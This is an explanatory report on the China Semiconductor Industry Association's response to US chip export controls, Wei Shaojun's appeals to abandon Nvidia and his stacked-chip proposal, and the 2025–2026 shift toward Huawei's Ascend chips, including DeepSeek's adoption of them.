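# The China Semiconductor Industry Association and China's drive for its own AI chips

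## The association and its response to US chip controls up to 2024

The China Semiconductor Industry Association (CSIA) is the national trade body of China's chip industry. Its members include chip designers, chip manufacturers, and suppliers of machines and materials. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted much of what these companies can buy abroad. It has also restricted China's access to the most powerful American AI chips, most of which come from Nvidia. CSIA has protested against the restrictions from the start. In December 2024 it also warned Chinese industry about American chips, and in 2025 one of its vice chairmen urged China to move away from Nvidia.

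CSIA is a trade association and cannot forbid anyone to buy a chip, whereas the Chinese government can and sometimes does. CSIA's officers are also professors and company chairmen, who speak at conferences in their own right. A formal CSIA statement, a remark by one of its officers and a state order therefore carry quite different weight, even when all three call for the same thing.

### Structure and ties to the state

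CSIA was founded in 1990, according to the business directory ZoomInfo, which is a weak source. The association had 744 members by March 2024, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese chip executives put faith in global cooperation despite intensifying US restrictions*. That is a small part of the industry by number of firms. Wei Shaojun, a CSIA vice chairman and head of its design branch, said in a June 2026 speech that China has about 3,900 chip design companies, 87 percent of which employ fewer than a hundred people (每经网, *中国半导体行业协会魏少军：八成以上集成电路设计企业为小微企业*, 2026).

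As of 27 October 2025, CSIA's chairman, Chen Nanxiang, also chaired Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), China's main maker of flash memory (DIGITIMES, *News tagged CSIA*). YMTC has a direct stake in the dispute because Washington put it on the Entity List in December 2022, which means American suppliers need a licence to ship to it.

Other officers have come from the government side. Zhou Zixue, an earlier chairman, had been chief economist and director of finance at the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, according to his FPD China biography, *Zhou Zixue*. Zhang Li, the secretary-general in November 2025, was also president of the China Electronics Information Industry Development Research Institute, according to Deep News' *China Semiconductor Industry Association Vice Chairman and Secretary-General Zhang Li Advocates Open* (2025). The institute belongs to the same ministry.

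CSIA represents Chinese chip companies on the World Semiconductor Council, where the industry associations of the main chip-producing regions meet. Talks on CSIA's membership began in 2001, and in 2003 the council and the American association complained about a Chinese tax preference. Under a 2000 policy, domestic chipmakers paid an effective value-added tax of no more than 3 percent, while imported chips were taxed at 17 percent. China dropped the preference in 2004. In June 2006 the council and CSIA signed a memorandum in Beijing that invited CSIA to apply for membership (Liu 2006, *Group set to join world council*). UPI (2006) described that week's ceremony as China's entry as a full member. That was probably premature, since the press release in DIGITIMES's *China Semiconductor Industry Association applies for World Semiconductor Council membership* mentions only an invitation to apply.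 CSIA did later join, and it has since usually cited the council's charter when criticizing Washington.

In its public statements, CSIA presents itself as a defender of Chinese chip companies and their partners in the global supply chain, and it addresses requests to the Chinese government as if from outside. But the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University in Washington, says in the introduction to its translation, *Four Chinese Industry Associations Issue Statements Condemning U.S. Sanctions* (2024), that the Communist Party controls every industry association in China. On that view, coordinated statements reflect the leadership's concerns.

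The careers of Zhou and Zhang fit that description. But a concern among the leadership is not yet an instruction to buyers, and CSIA's members had their own commercial reasons to object. Some had lost suppliers, and others stood to gain customers if Chinese firms bought fewer American chips. The party's control and the members' interests both pushed the association toward the same position in 2024, so its statements alone cannot show which mattered more.

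### How an AI chip comes to exist

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor for the arithmetic that AI models need, chiefly multiplying very large grids of numbers. Developers use these chips to build models from data (training) and to run the finished models for users (inference). Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) dominate the world market. The best-known Chinese alternative is the Ascend line from the telecoms company Huawei.

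Engineers begin work on a chip by describing its circuit in a specialized code. Electronic design automation (EDA) tools turn this code into a layout of billions of transistors and check it for errors. Three companies with large American operations supply most of these tools.

Most chip designers do not own a factory. They send the layout to a foundry, a company that makes chips for others, such as TSMC in Taiwan or SMIC in China. The foundry builds up the circuit layer by layer on a disc of silicon. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern of light onto a sensitive coating, and other machines then etch material away or deposit more of it. Each generation of this technology is called a process node and labelled with a size, such as 14 or 7 nanometres. Smaller numbers mean more advanced processes, which fit more transistors in the same area, though the number no longer corresponds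 to any one measurement on the chip.

Equipment limits what Chinese foundries can make. Foundries print the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. ASML has never delivered one to a Chinese chipmaker. A foundry can reach comparable sizes with the previous generation of machines, which use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, by exposing one layer several times. This takes longer and tends to lower the yield, the share of chips on each disc that work. The process also uses very pure chemicals and light-sensitive coatings, many of them from Japan.

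An AI chip also needs memory. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips placed close enough to the processor to feed it data at great speed. Without it, a fast processor is idle much of the time. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and the American company Micron make nearly all of the world's supply.

The final difficulty is software. Over more than a decade, researchers wrote most AI software on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. A developer who switches to a Huawei chip has to move that code to a different platform, find what no longer works and retune it for speed. A Chinese chip can therefore match an Nvidia chip in raw arithmetic and still be harder to use.

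### State policy before the controls, and the controls themselves

Localization, the replacement of foreign chips, equipment and materials with Chinese ones, was official policy for years before the first of the three big rounds of American controls. The tax preference of 2000 was an early example. In 2014 the government set up the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, which pools money from the finance ministry, the China Development Bank and state companies such as China Tobacco. The fund's third phase, worth 344 billion yuan, had begun to invest by March 2026, according to the commentator 孙 (2026) in *从“四连冠”看中国“芯”的攀登*. Made in China 2025, an industrial strategy that the trade body SEMI dates to 2015, came with a goal of 70 percent domestic production, but in 2020 imports still accounted for more than 83 percent of chip sales in China.

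That round came on 7 October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export control agency, began to require a licence for any chip that met two thresholds. The first, for computing power, was 4,800, calculated by multiplying a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the bit length of each operation. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives 312 × 16 = 4,992. The second was a speed of 600 gigabytes a second for exchanging data with other chips, which the A100 also reached.

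The same rule also affected foundries and equipment suppliers. TSMC uses American tools, so BIS could stop it from making Chinese-designed chips that exceeded the thresholds. American companies also needed a licence to supply Chinese factories that made advanced memory or processors at about 14 nanometres or below. In January 2023 Japan and the Netherlands, the other main producers of chipmaking equipment, agreed to restrictions of their own.

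Nvidia soon found a way to keep selling. Its A800, a version of the A100 for China, had the same computing power but a slower link to other chips, which put it under the second threshold. In October 2023, BIS closed this gap by dropping the condition about the link. It kept the measure of computing power, now called total processing performance (TPP), and added a limit on TPP per square millimetre of chip to stop designers from avoiding the rule by splitting one large chip into several small ones. The A800 and the more powerful H800 now needed licences. SCMP reported that Nvidia developed three more models for Chinese customers, the H20, L20 and L2. The H20's TPP was 2,368 (148 × 16), just below the 2,400 at which one of the rule's lower tiers began. This second round of controls mainly concerned finished chips, though BIS also tightened the equipment rules.

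On 2 December 2024 the United States added about 140 more Chinese companies to the Entity List, many of them makers of chip equipment, and widened its controls on equipment and design software. It also restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The HBM restriction mattered most for AI chips, because a Chinese company with a good design and a willing Chinese foundry would now struggle to get the memory it needed. None of the three rounds of controls covered CUDA itself, so Chinese developers lose the use of it only as far as they lose Nvidia's hardware.

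### From protest to a warning

CSIA had published protests against earlier steps in October 2022, in February 2023 after the US agreement with Japan and the Netherlands, and in April 2023 over Japan's plans to restrict equipment exports. It addressed these protests mostly to governments.

Its chairman, meanwhile, was friendly toward the American chip industry in public. At Semicon China, a trade fair in Shanghai, in March 2024, Chen said that Chinese companies were excited about Nvidia's progress and that speeches by its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had convinced him of the industry's future. He also said that China's chip market "belongs to the world". SCMP noted that none of the keynote speakers directly mentioned the American sanctions. They had something to lose by a quarrel, since China's spending on chipmaking equipment had risen 28 percent in 2023, to 36 billion dollars, while worldwide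 sales fell slightly, and many of the machines came from abroad. Chen was speaking at a trade fair, and his remarks did not commit the association, but nothing in them suggests that its leadership was then preparing its members for a break with American suppliers.

Nine months later, the day after the third round of controls, CSIA posted a short text under the heading "Statement!". The association opened with familiar complaints that Washington was undermining the fair trade purpose of the World Trade Organization and violating the spirit of the World Semiconductor Council's charter. It then argued that the controls also hurt American companies by disrupting their supply chains and raising their costs, and that this made the supply of American chips unstable. Its conclusion, which made headlines, was that American chips were "no longer safe and reliable" and that the relevant Chinese industries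 would have to be careful about buying them.

CSIA described a supply risk that faces any buyer whose supplier may have to stop deliveries at short notice. Chinese companies had by then seen this happen with the A100, the A800 and the H800. CSIA did not allege defects, hidden access or spying. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, so a reader could take the phrase as a hint at such problems, but nothing else in the text develops that hint.

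In the final paragraph, however, CSIA said that China's chip industry had grown through globalization and would always keep to open cooperation. It called on companies in other countries to become reliable suppliers and asked Beijing to support the stable development of such suppliers. It did not say that the suppliers had to be Chinese, so a Korean memory maker or a European producer of car chips could qualify.

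Three other associations published statements on the same day, and CSET translated all four together. All four advised caution in buying American chips, and they were almost certainly coordinated. The car and telecoms associations, like CSIA, called those chips no longer reliable or safe, while the internet association wrote only of shaken trust and confidence. The China Association of Automobile Manufacturers applied the warning to car chips and advised carmakers to be cautious, but it also invited foreign chip companies to invest in China and do joint research there. The China Association of Communication Enterprises, which represents the telecoms industry, used the harshest language ("economic and technological bullying") and made the most concrete request of the government, asking it to investigate the supply chain security of critical information infrastructure. The request carried weight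 because Beijing had used a similar procedure in May 2023, when its internet regulator told operators of such infrastructure to stop buying from Micron.

The Internet Society of China came closest to telling companies what to buy instead. It urged them to take countermeasures, work more with chip companies from other countries, and actively use chips made in China by domestic and foreign companies. The telecoms association also wanted domestic and foreign companies' products treated equally. By this standard, memory from Samsung's factories in Xi'an would count as a local product. The approach offered less to AI developers, because no foreign company was making leading AI accelerators in mainland China. TSMC made Nvidia's in Taiwan.

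In the four texts, the associations complained that the United States was withholding semiconductor equipment, but they advised caution only about American chips. CSET goes beyond their wording when it summarizes all four as encouragement to reconsider buying American equipment as well as chips. Chinese factories still depended on American machines they could not easily replace, so a call to avoid them would have hurt CSIA's own members.

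None of the four associations asked for a ban on American chips. On the same day, the commerce ministry prohibited exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, metals used in chips and weapons, but the government issued no comparable order that day on buying American chips. The associations set no deadline or penalty and left each company to decide how cautious to be. A carmaker might be able to be very cautious, because most of its chips come from older processes with several suppliers. A company training large AI models had fewer choices, and CSIA's statement gave it little guidance, naming neither Nvidia nor any Chinese chip that could replace Nvidia's.

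## The 2025 call to stop using Nvidia chips

In December 2024, CSIA warned Chinese companies that the supply of American chips was unstable. Four months later, sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China stopped. Nvidia had designed the H20 to comply with American export rules, but on 9 April 2025 the US government told the company it now needed a licence to export the chip to China. Nvidia had already sold 4.6 billion dollars' worth that quarter. NVIDIA (2025) reported that it could not ship another 2.5 billion dollars' worth and had taken a charge of 4.5 billion dollars for surplus stock and purchase commitments. It expected to lose about 8 billion dollars in H20 sales the following quarter.

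Washington relented in July and assured Nvidia that it would grant licences. Tencent then said it was applying to buy Nvidia chips, according to The Star's *China’s open source AI is ‘a catalyst for global progress’* (2025). In August the US government licensed certain H20 products for certain customers, according to a company filing quoted in Capital Brief's *Nvidia beats earnings, launches US$60b buyback but shares fall*. Nvidia still left the H20 out of its next sales forecast, citing "geopolitical issues".

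By then, Chinese regulators had also reportedly told domestic companies to avoid the H20, according to TrendForce's *China Accelerates AI Chip Independence Drive, Reportedly Aiming 70% Self-Sufficiency by 2027*. Shanghai wanted 70 percent of the chips in its data centres to be domestic by 2027. TrendForce nevertheless raised its estimate of the foreign share of China's AI chip purchases from 42 to 49 percent once the H20 was allowed back, so it evidently expected many companies to keep buying foreign chips.

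In mid-September the Chinese government went further when the Cyberspace Administration of China, its internet regulator, told large technology companies to stop testing another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D, and to cancel their orders. Several had planned to buy tens of thousands. The instruction was not public, and Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025) relied on unnamed people familiar with it. The Financial Times, which broke the story, first wrote that the order covered "all" Nvidia AI chips but later removed the word, according to a correction in Bloomberg's *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025).

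The order therefore covered only one model, which buyers may not have badly wanted. According to the risk consultancy RANE, some reports put its AI performance below that of the RTX 5090, a cheaper Nvidia chip that was reaching China through the black market. But Washington already barred Nvidia from selling its best chips to China, and Beijing was now discouraging purchases of both the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D, which left Nvidia little to sell to Chinese data centres. Huang said he was "disappointed" (Gordon, 2025, *Nvidia shares drop, China tech surges as Beijing tries to push homegrown*).

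### CSIA's notice on chip origin

CSIA had issued a formal notice of its own in April, during the tariff war between China and the United States, but that notice spared Nvidia. On 11 April the Chinese government raised its retaliatory tariff on American goods to 125 percent. Chip importers did not know which chips counted as American, because a company may design a chip in California and have it made in Taiwan and packaged in Malaysia.

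The association's "urgent notice" of the same day recommended that importers declare a chip's origin as the place where a factory made its wafer, the silicon disc that carries the circuits, regardless of where the chip was later cut out and packaged. CSIA based this on existing customs rules, according to SMM's *Regarding the "Origin" Identification Rules* (2025).

CSIA did not raise any tariff and has no power to. But its notice surprised many investors, who had assumed that the tariff depended on where a chip was packaged, analysts at the brokerage Bernstein told Baptista and Pan (2025, *US chipmakers outsourcing manufacturing will escape China's tariffs*). Texas Instruments and Intel make wafers in the United States and send them to Southeast Asia for packaging. Under the notice, their chips faced the full 125 percent tariff, which would stop such imports almost overnight and hurt Chinese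 manufacturers that needed them, according to Trivium China's *China says 125% tariff will hit US-origin chips*.

Nvidia's GPUs escaped the tariff because they were made in TSMC's factories in Taiwan, as the state broadcaster CGTN noted in *China's tariff on chips is not as widespread as you might think* (2025). In December, CSIA had advised caution about American chips in general. Four months later, the definition in its notice exempted the American chips that Chinese AI developers most wanted and left the tariff on older types of chip, which Chinese foundries could more easily replace.

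### Wei Shaojun's appeal in Singapore

On 11 September, a few days before the regulator's instruction, Wei Shaojun gave a fifteen-minute keynote at a business forum in Singapore. The organiser, Caixin Global (2025), listed him in the programme as a professor at Tsinghua University and a fellow of the IEEE, an engineers' professional body, and did not mention CSIA. News reports gave more prominence to his post as CSIA vice chairman, and Caixin used both titles when it published an article by Wei based on the talk. His appeal is best read as the view of a senior CSIA officer speaking as an academic, rather than as a CSIA position.

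Caixin Global's *China's Chip Strategy for the AI Era* (2025) opens with the claim that American policy is about more than chips, because the United States and China are racing to dominate AI. Wei divides human activity into perception, decision-making and execution. He writes that the Industrial Revolution mechanized execution, the information age extended perception, and AI now reaches into decision-making. If he is right, a country that runs its AI on a rival's chips depends on that rival for help in making some of its decisions.

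At the forum, Wei applied this to all of Asia, saying its countries were copying the American way of developing AI, which trains large language models on GPUs from Nvidia or AMD. He said this dependence could become "lethal", according to Tom's Hardware's *Top China silicon figure calls on country to stop using Nvidia GPUs*, which drew on a Bloomberg report. He wanted Asia to find its own approach to both algorithms and computing hardware, and China to develop processors specifically for large language models. He cited DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had made strong models without the best chips, as evidence that this was possible. He conceded that China's chip industry was years behind those of the United States and Taiwan.

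Wei took Beijing's opposition to the H20 as a sign that China was serious about independence. The government had begun to steer buyers away from Nvidia before he spoke, so his appeal is very unlikely to have started the policy. But he objected to Nvidia's GPUs in general, which went further than the reported state instructions about particular models.

Tom's Hardware was sceptical about the technical argument. It said that Nvidia's data centre chips have almost nothing left to do with graphics and that specialised chips had yet to gain traction in AI. The second point is too strong, because Google has trained its own models on specialised chips, TPUs, for years. The harder problem is that a chip built for today's models may work poorly for the next generation. Wei seems to have been aware of this. In a speech that November, he said that AI algorithms were still at an early stage and that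 new chips had to remain programmable.

### The proposal for a stacked chip

Wei also described a design in his November speech, though reports disagree about where he gave it. 3DTested's *China claims domestically-designed 14nm logic chips can rival 4nm Nvidia silicon* places the event, the Global CEO Summit, in Beijing. The summit was almost certainly in Shenzhen. CNToolbox's *2025 International Integrated Circuit Exhibition and Symposium* (2025) describes it as part of a trade exhibition there, and a summary of the South China Morning Post's report also places it in Shenzhen. The confusion may come from a similarly named summit that opened in Beijing on 23 November, where CSIA's secretary-general, Zhang Li, called for open cooperation, according to Deep News.

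Two days later, Wei's tone was quite different. He said that the era of "harmonious" coexistence with the United States was over and that China must "decisively abandon the U.S. technological route", according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *Top Chinese chip expert*. He described a triple dependence on Nvidia, in models, chip architecture and software. Developers design models that run well on Nvidia's GPUs and write the software in CUDA, and Nvidia then adapts its next GPUs to those models. Each round makes it harder for anyone to adopt a different chip. China also had only about a seventh of America's computing power, by Wei's estimate, and could not freely make chips at 5 nanometres or below.

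He proposed accepting older manufacturing processes and reducing the movement of data. The research group Epoch AI explains that the speed of the logic die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic, depends partly on how well the rest of the chip supplies it with data. A more advanced logic process does little to help a chip that does not get data fast enough.

In Wei's design, one Chinese factory would make the logic die at 14 nanometres and another would make DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, at 18 nanometres. Hybrid bonding would then join the two face to face. Chipmakers usually connect stacked dies with small bumps of solder, but hybrid bonding fuses the copper contacts on the two surfaces directly, at spacings below 10 micrometres. At 10 micrometres, a grid has 10,000 contacts per square millimetre, and halving the spacing quadruples that number.

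So many connections can carry a great deal of data at once. Each is also only micrometres long, so signals arrive sooner and the chip uses less energy to charge the wire. Tom's Hardware's *China's hybrid-bonded AI accelerators could rival Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs* gives an existing example, an AMD processor with extra memory bonded on top. Its link carries 2.5 terabytes a second at 0.05 picojoules per bit, which works out at one watt. Wei gave no such figure for his own design. His design would also use software to rearrange the computing units to suit each task.

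The design needs no EUV machines, since foundries can make 14-nanometre chips with the older DUV technology. It would also replace the restricted HBM with ordinary DRAM. Wei spoke of a "fully home-grown supply chain". But the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China using “chip stacking” to reach performance of embargoed Nvidia GPUs* points out that American controls on chipmaking equipment already apply to logic at 14 nanometres and below and to DRAM at 18 nanometres and below. Wei's design uses 14-nanometre logic and 18-nanometre DRAM, so the controls cover both. China could use production lines it already had, but to add more it would need Chinese machines or American licences.

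### What the claimed figures imply

Wei claimed 120 trillion operations a second and 2 trillion per watt, so the chip would draw 60 watts. Nvidia's H100, a 4-nanometre chip from 2022, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second and draws up to 700 watts, or about 1.4 trillion per watt. If Wei's figure is also for 16-bit numbers, it would take about eight of his chips to match one H100, and together they would draw around 500 watts. That would be remarkable for a 14-nanometre chip, which uses more energy for each calculation than a 4-nanometre one and would have to save all of that extra energy when moving data.

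However, Wei did not give the numerical precision of his figure, and the comparison depends on it. An H100 works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. If Wei's 120 trillion are 8-bit operations, matching one H100 would take more than sixteen of his chips. Together they would draw nearly 1,000 watts, eliminating the claimed efficiency advantage.

According to a Chinese report, Wei said that these figures surpassed Nvidia's A100. TrendForce's *China Claims New Architecture Using 14nm Logic and 18nm DRAM Could Match* (2025) objected that the A100 reaches 312 trillion operations a second. Wei may have meant efficiency, in which case the claim could be true, but one of his chips would have a lower total speed at 16 bits than even the H20, which reaches 148 trillion operations a second.

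Wei also said that a supercomputing centre built with this technology could reach 10²¹ operations a second, use 85 percent less energy than one with a traditional architecture, and cost 57 percent as much. The centre would need about 8.3 million chips at 120 trillion operations a second each, and they would draw 500 megawatts before cooling and networking. If that is an 85 percent saving, the traditional centre would perform only about 0.3 trillion operations a second per watt, far fewer than an H100. Wei did not say what he was comparing his design with, but it was apparently much less efficient than Nvidia's current chips. Software would also have to divide each job among millions of chips and synchronise them, and the links between chips would be far slower than those inside the stack.

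Wei did not name a manufacturer or confirm that anyone had made a working chip. He published no yield figures or independent tests. 3DTested reports that he chose to "leave some suspense" and promised details later. Tom's Hardware called the design hypothetical. Heat is an obvious difficulty, because the logic die warms the memory bonded to it. Manufacturing is another, because Chinese foundries had experience with 14-nanometre logic but not with bonding logic to memory in large volumes.

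In May 2026 Huawei presented a related method, LogicFolding, which stacks digital, analog and memory circuits so that chips from older processes work more efficiently, according to Caixin Global's *Tech Brief (May 26)* (2026). Huawei planned to use it first in its Kirin processors that autumn. Kirin chips go mainly into phones, so this would not be the AI accelerator that Wei described.

### DeepSeek's attempt to train on Huawei chips

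DeepSeek's experience in 2025 showed how hard it could be for Chinese buyers to replace Nvidia's chips with existing Chinese ones. After the company released its R1 model in January, Chinese officials encouraged it to use Huawei's Ascend processors instead of Nvidia's. DeepSeek tried to train its next model, R2, on the Ascend chips and ran into persistent technical problems. It then used Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for inference, according to three people cited in a Financial Times report that insideHPC summarized in *DeepSeek Model Delay Forces Use of NVIDIA GPUs* (2025).

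Huawei sent engineers to DeepSeek's office, but the team still could not complete a successful training run. The Ascend chips were less stable than Nvidia's, with slower links between chips and worse software, according to a summary of the same report in SemiWiki's *Difficulties training the start-up’s latest model with Huawei’s Ascend chips*. These weaknesses matter most in training, where thousands of chips may work on one model for weeks and exchange results constantly. A slow link holds up the whole group, and a single failure can interrupt the run. These problems matter less in inference, because a much smaller group of chips can answer each user's request.

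All of this comes from one newspaper's unnamed sources, and it describes the Ascend chips and software of early 2025, which Huawei has since developed further. But it bears directly on Wei's argument, because in Singapore he cited DeepSeek as proof that China could advance without the best hardware. A month earlier, the Financial Times had reported that DeepSeek had gone back to Nvidia chips to train its next model.

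## Domestic AI chips in 2026: sales, performance and production

Chinese companies kept buying Nvidia's chips after Wei's appeal, but far fewer of them. The market research firm IDC estimated that Chinese suppliers shipped 1.65 million of the roughly 4 million AI chips sold in China in 2025, or 41 percent. Huawei alone shipped 812,000. In the first half of 2026, Huawei shipped 572,000, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier, while Nvidia's shipments fell 44 percent to 678,000, according to IDC figures in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Nvidia had 34 percent of the market, Huawei 28, Alibaba's chip unit T-Head 7, Cambricon 5, Baidu's Kunlunxin 4 and Hygon 3.

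### Competing claims about market share

In September 2026 Eric Xu, one of Huawei's top executives, said that Ascend chips had overtaken Nvidia's in China. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reports that he relied on Huawei's own data and conceded that Nvidia's Chinese market share was hard to establish. IDC's count, which ends in June, puts Nvidia ahead by about 106,000 chips. Both statements could be true, because Xu may have been describing a later period, or revenue rather than units.

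Forecasts for the whole year varied widely. The brokerage Bernstein expected Nvidia's share to fall from about 40 percent in 2025 to 8 percent in 2026, and Huawei's to reach about 50 percent, according to ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). Unless Bernstein and IDC count different things, 8 percent now looks much too low. If the market stayed the same size in the second half and Nvidia sold nothing, it would still end the year with a 17 percent share. TrendForce's forecast was closer to IDC's count. It expected foreign suppliers to have 21 percent of the AI server market, Chinese chip suppliers 56 percent, and chips that Chinese internet companies design for themselves 23 percent, according to Deng's *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (2026).

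Conflicting rules in Washington and Beijing explain part of Nvidia's decline. By March 2026 Nvidia had American licences to sell China the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20. But Tom's Hardware, citing the Financial Times, reported that Beijing had told Chinese technology companies to use Nvidia chips only in their operations abroad. The American licences required buyers to use the chips only inside China. Companies could not obey both rules, and the shipments stalled at customs. Small batches eventually went through, but they brought in less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data centre revenue in its second quarter, according to ServerNews.

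Cambricon, a Chinese AI chip company, grew quickly from a small base. Fortune (2025) reported that its revenue rose 4,300 percent. Deng names Cambricon and Huawei as leading Chinese suppliers, but Cambricon's 5 percent share in IDC's figures works out at only about 100,000 chips in six months, less than a fifth of Huawei's total.

In May 2026, nine Chinese AI chips reportedly received a security certification for sale to state buyers. None was Cambricon's, though the company may not have applied. The omission probably matters less to Cambricon than it would to a supplier of government offices, because big internet companies account for much of the demand for its chips.

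### From units to computing power

IDC counts chips, which differ greatly in computing power. Total processing performance (TPP), the measure used in the American export rules, allows a rough conversion from chip counts to computing power. Huawei's Ascend 950 performs about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, for a TPP of 1,000 × 8 = 8,000. The H200, like the older H100, performs 1,979 trillion, for a TPP of about 15,800.

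If every chip Huawei shipped in the first half of 2026 was an Ascend 950 and every Nvidia chip was an H200, Huawei's 572,000 chips would have a combined TPP of 4.6 billion and Nvidia's 678,000 would have 10.7 billion. Huawei shipped 46 percent of the two companies' units but, on this assumption, would account for only 30 percent of their computing power.

However, the result depends on which Nvidia chips China received. If they were H20s, which have a TPP of only 2,368, Nvidia's total would drop to 1.6 billion and Huawei's share of the computing power would rise to 74 percent. 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) points out that IDC did not specify which products it had counted, or whether they included Nvidia's advanced B200 and B300. Nvidia cannot sell those two to China directly, but smugglers bring some in. Each B300 has a TPP of about 54,000, nearly as much as seven Ascend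 950s, so even a modest number would noticeably raise Nvidia's share.

### Huawei's chips beside Nvidia's

Huawei sells the Ascend 950 in two versions, which have the same processor but different memory to suit the two stages of inference. In the first stage, prefill, the chip processes the user's whole input at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. In the second, decode, it produces the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it has to read much of the model from memory again for each token. Decode therefore depends heavily on memory bandwidth, the speed at which data reaches the processor. The 950PR, for prefill, uses slower but more plentiful memory, while the 950DT, for decode, uses faster memory.

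| Chip | First shipments | TPP | Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 15,800 | 3.35 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | 54,000 | 8 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | early 2026 | 8,000 | 1.6 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | second half of 2026 | 8,000 | 4 |
| Huawei Ascend 970 | planned for 2028 | about 32,000 | 14.4 |

Some analysts told the Associated Press that the 950 series was "by some measures" roughly comparable to the H200. The comparison is reasonable for the 950DT's memory bandwidth, but the 950 has only half the computing power of a chip that Nvidia launched in 2022. Huawei plans to double computing power with the Ascend 960 in 2027 and again with the 970 in 2028. Epoch AI expects the 970 to be the first Ascend chip that comes close to Nvidia's B200, about four years after the B200 appeared.

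Huawei partly makes up for this by connecting more chips. Nvidia links 72 GPUs in a rack so that all of them can exchange data at full speed at once. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 does the same with 384 chips. Its newer SuperPoD connects up to 8,192, but not at full speed between every pair, because data travelling between distant chips passes through shared links that can become congested. The arrangement suits models made of many specialised parts ("experts"), because engineers can spread the parts over many chips so that each chip holds less of the model. Its performance on other jobs is hard to judge because Huawei has not published the bandwidth between the two halves of the system.

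### Adapting a model to a chip

AI companies in China now often announce that a new model works on domestic chips from the day of its release, which is known as "Day 0" adaptation. More than ten Chinese chipmakers had completed this adaptation when SenseTime released SenseNova Loop-9B on 17 November 2026, according to *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands* (Chen, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times.

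A model is a sequence of mathematical operations, each of which needs a small program, or kernel, written for the chip. Engineers check which operations the chip's software already supports and write kernels for the rest. They then fit the model into the chip's memory. If it is too large for one chip, they work out how to divide it among several and pass results between them. Finally, they compare the model's outputs with those from the original hardware and begin tuning it for speed. Day 0 support can mean no more than that the earlier steps are complete. Chen says that it can shorten the wait before customers start testing, but that chips still need optimisation for operators, memory and parallel computing.

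On 30 September 2026, DeepSeek released versions of six software components for Huawei's Ascend chips, according to Shan and Patel (2026) in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*. The components include TileLang, a language for writing kernels, and libraries for matrix multiplication, attention (the operation that relates each token to earlier ones) and communication between chips. DeepSeek improved two of these libraries in late November. On 1 December it released the code that combines such components into a working service and schedules users' requests.

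Shan and Patel describe CANN, Huawei's software, as already mature and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's technology by 2028, or even 2027. Epoch AI considers CANN years behind CUDA. DeepSeek's work supports both views to some extent. A capable laboratory can now get good results from Ascend, but DeepSeek had to write or port much of the necessary software itself, and few of Huawei's other customers have comparable engineers.

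### DeepSeek's measurements

DeepSeek also published figures from its live service, which runs its V4.1 Flash model on the 950DT. With inputs averaging about 98,000 tokens, half of the requests received their first token within 277 milliseconds, and answers then arrived at about 138 tokens a second, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026). Each card processed about 930,000 input tokens a second. This rate was so high because 97.2 percent of the input repeated text whose results the system had already stored, as happens in long conversations and when AI agents reread the same files. Each card computed only the remaining 2.8 percent, or about 26,000 tokens a second.

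DeepSeek compared the 950DT with an unnamed rival product. 赵 (2026), in *DeepSeek揭秘！昇腾每卡每小时挣118元*, infers from the software's hardware requirements that this was Nvidia's B200 or GB200. When few users were active, the Ascend system produced a single answer at 94 percent of the rival's speed. Under heavy use, each card reached only 33 percent of the rival's throughput in prefill and 42 percent in decode, according to 中财网's *DeepSeek昇腾推理规模化落地 国产AI算力商业化提速* (2026). Producing a single answer leaves much of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle, so Nvidia's advantage in arithmetic has little effect until many users share the hardware. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the B200, have twice the 950DT's memory bandwidth, which alone would suggest a decode figure of about 50 percent, not far above the 42 percent reported.

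At 80 percent load and off-peak prices, a 950DT earned 117.9 yuan an hour, 37 percent of the 318.1 yuan earned by its Nvidia rival. Epoch AI assumes a price of about 20,000 dollars for the 950DT and 40,000 for a B300. At those prices, a buyer free to choose either would earn more per dollar from Nvidia. But DeepSeek cannot legally buy Blackwell chips for its Chinese data centres, and the 950DT still looks very profitable. At 117.9 yuan an hour, it would earn back its price in about seven weeks, before the cost of the rest of the server, electricity and staff. That helps explain how Huawei could raise the chip's price by 60 percent, an increase reported in The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026).

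### Training remains harder

All of DeepSeek's figures are for inference. The Straits Times reported in September that DeepSeek and other leading Chinese laboratories still trained their models largely on Nvidia chips but used a larger share of domestic chips to run them. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) drew the same distinction in July. According to 赵, several news reports have said that DeepSeek will train a new model on the next generation of Ascend chips. DeepSeek has not announced a completed run.

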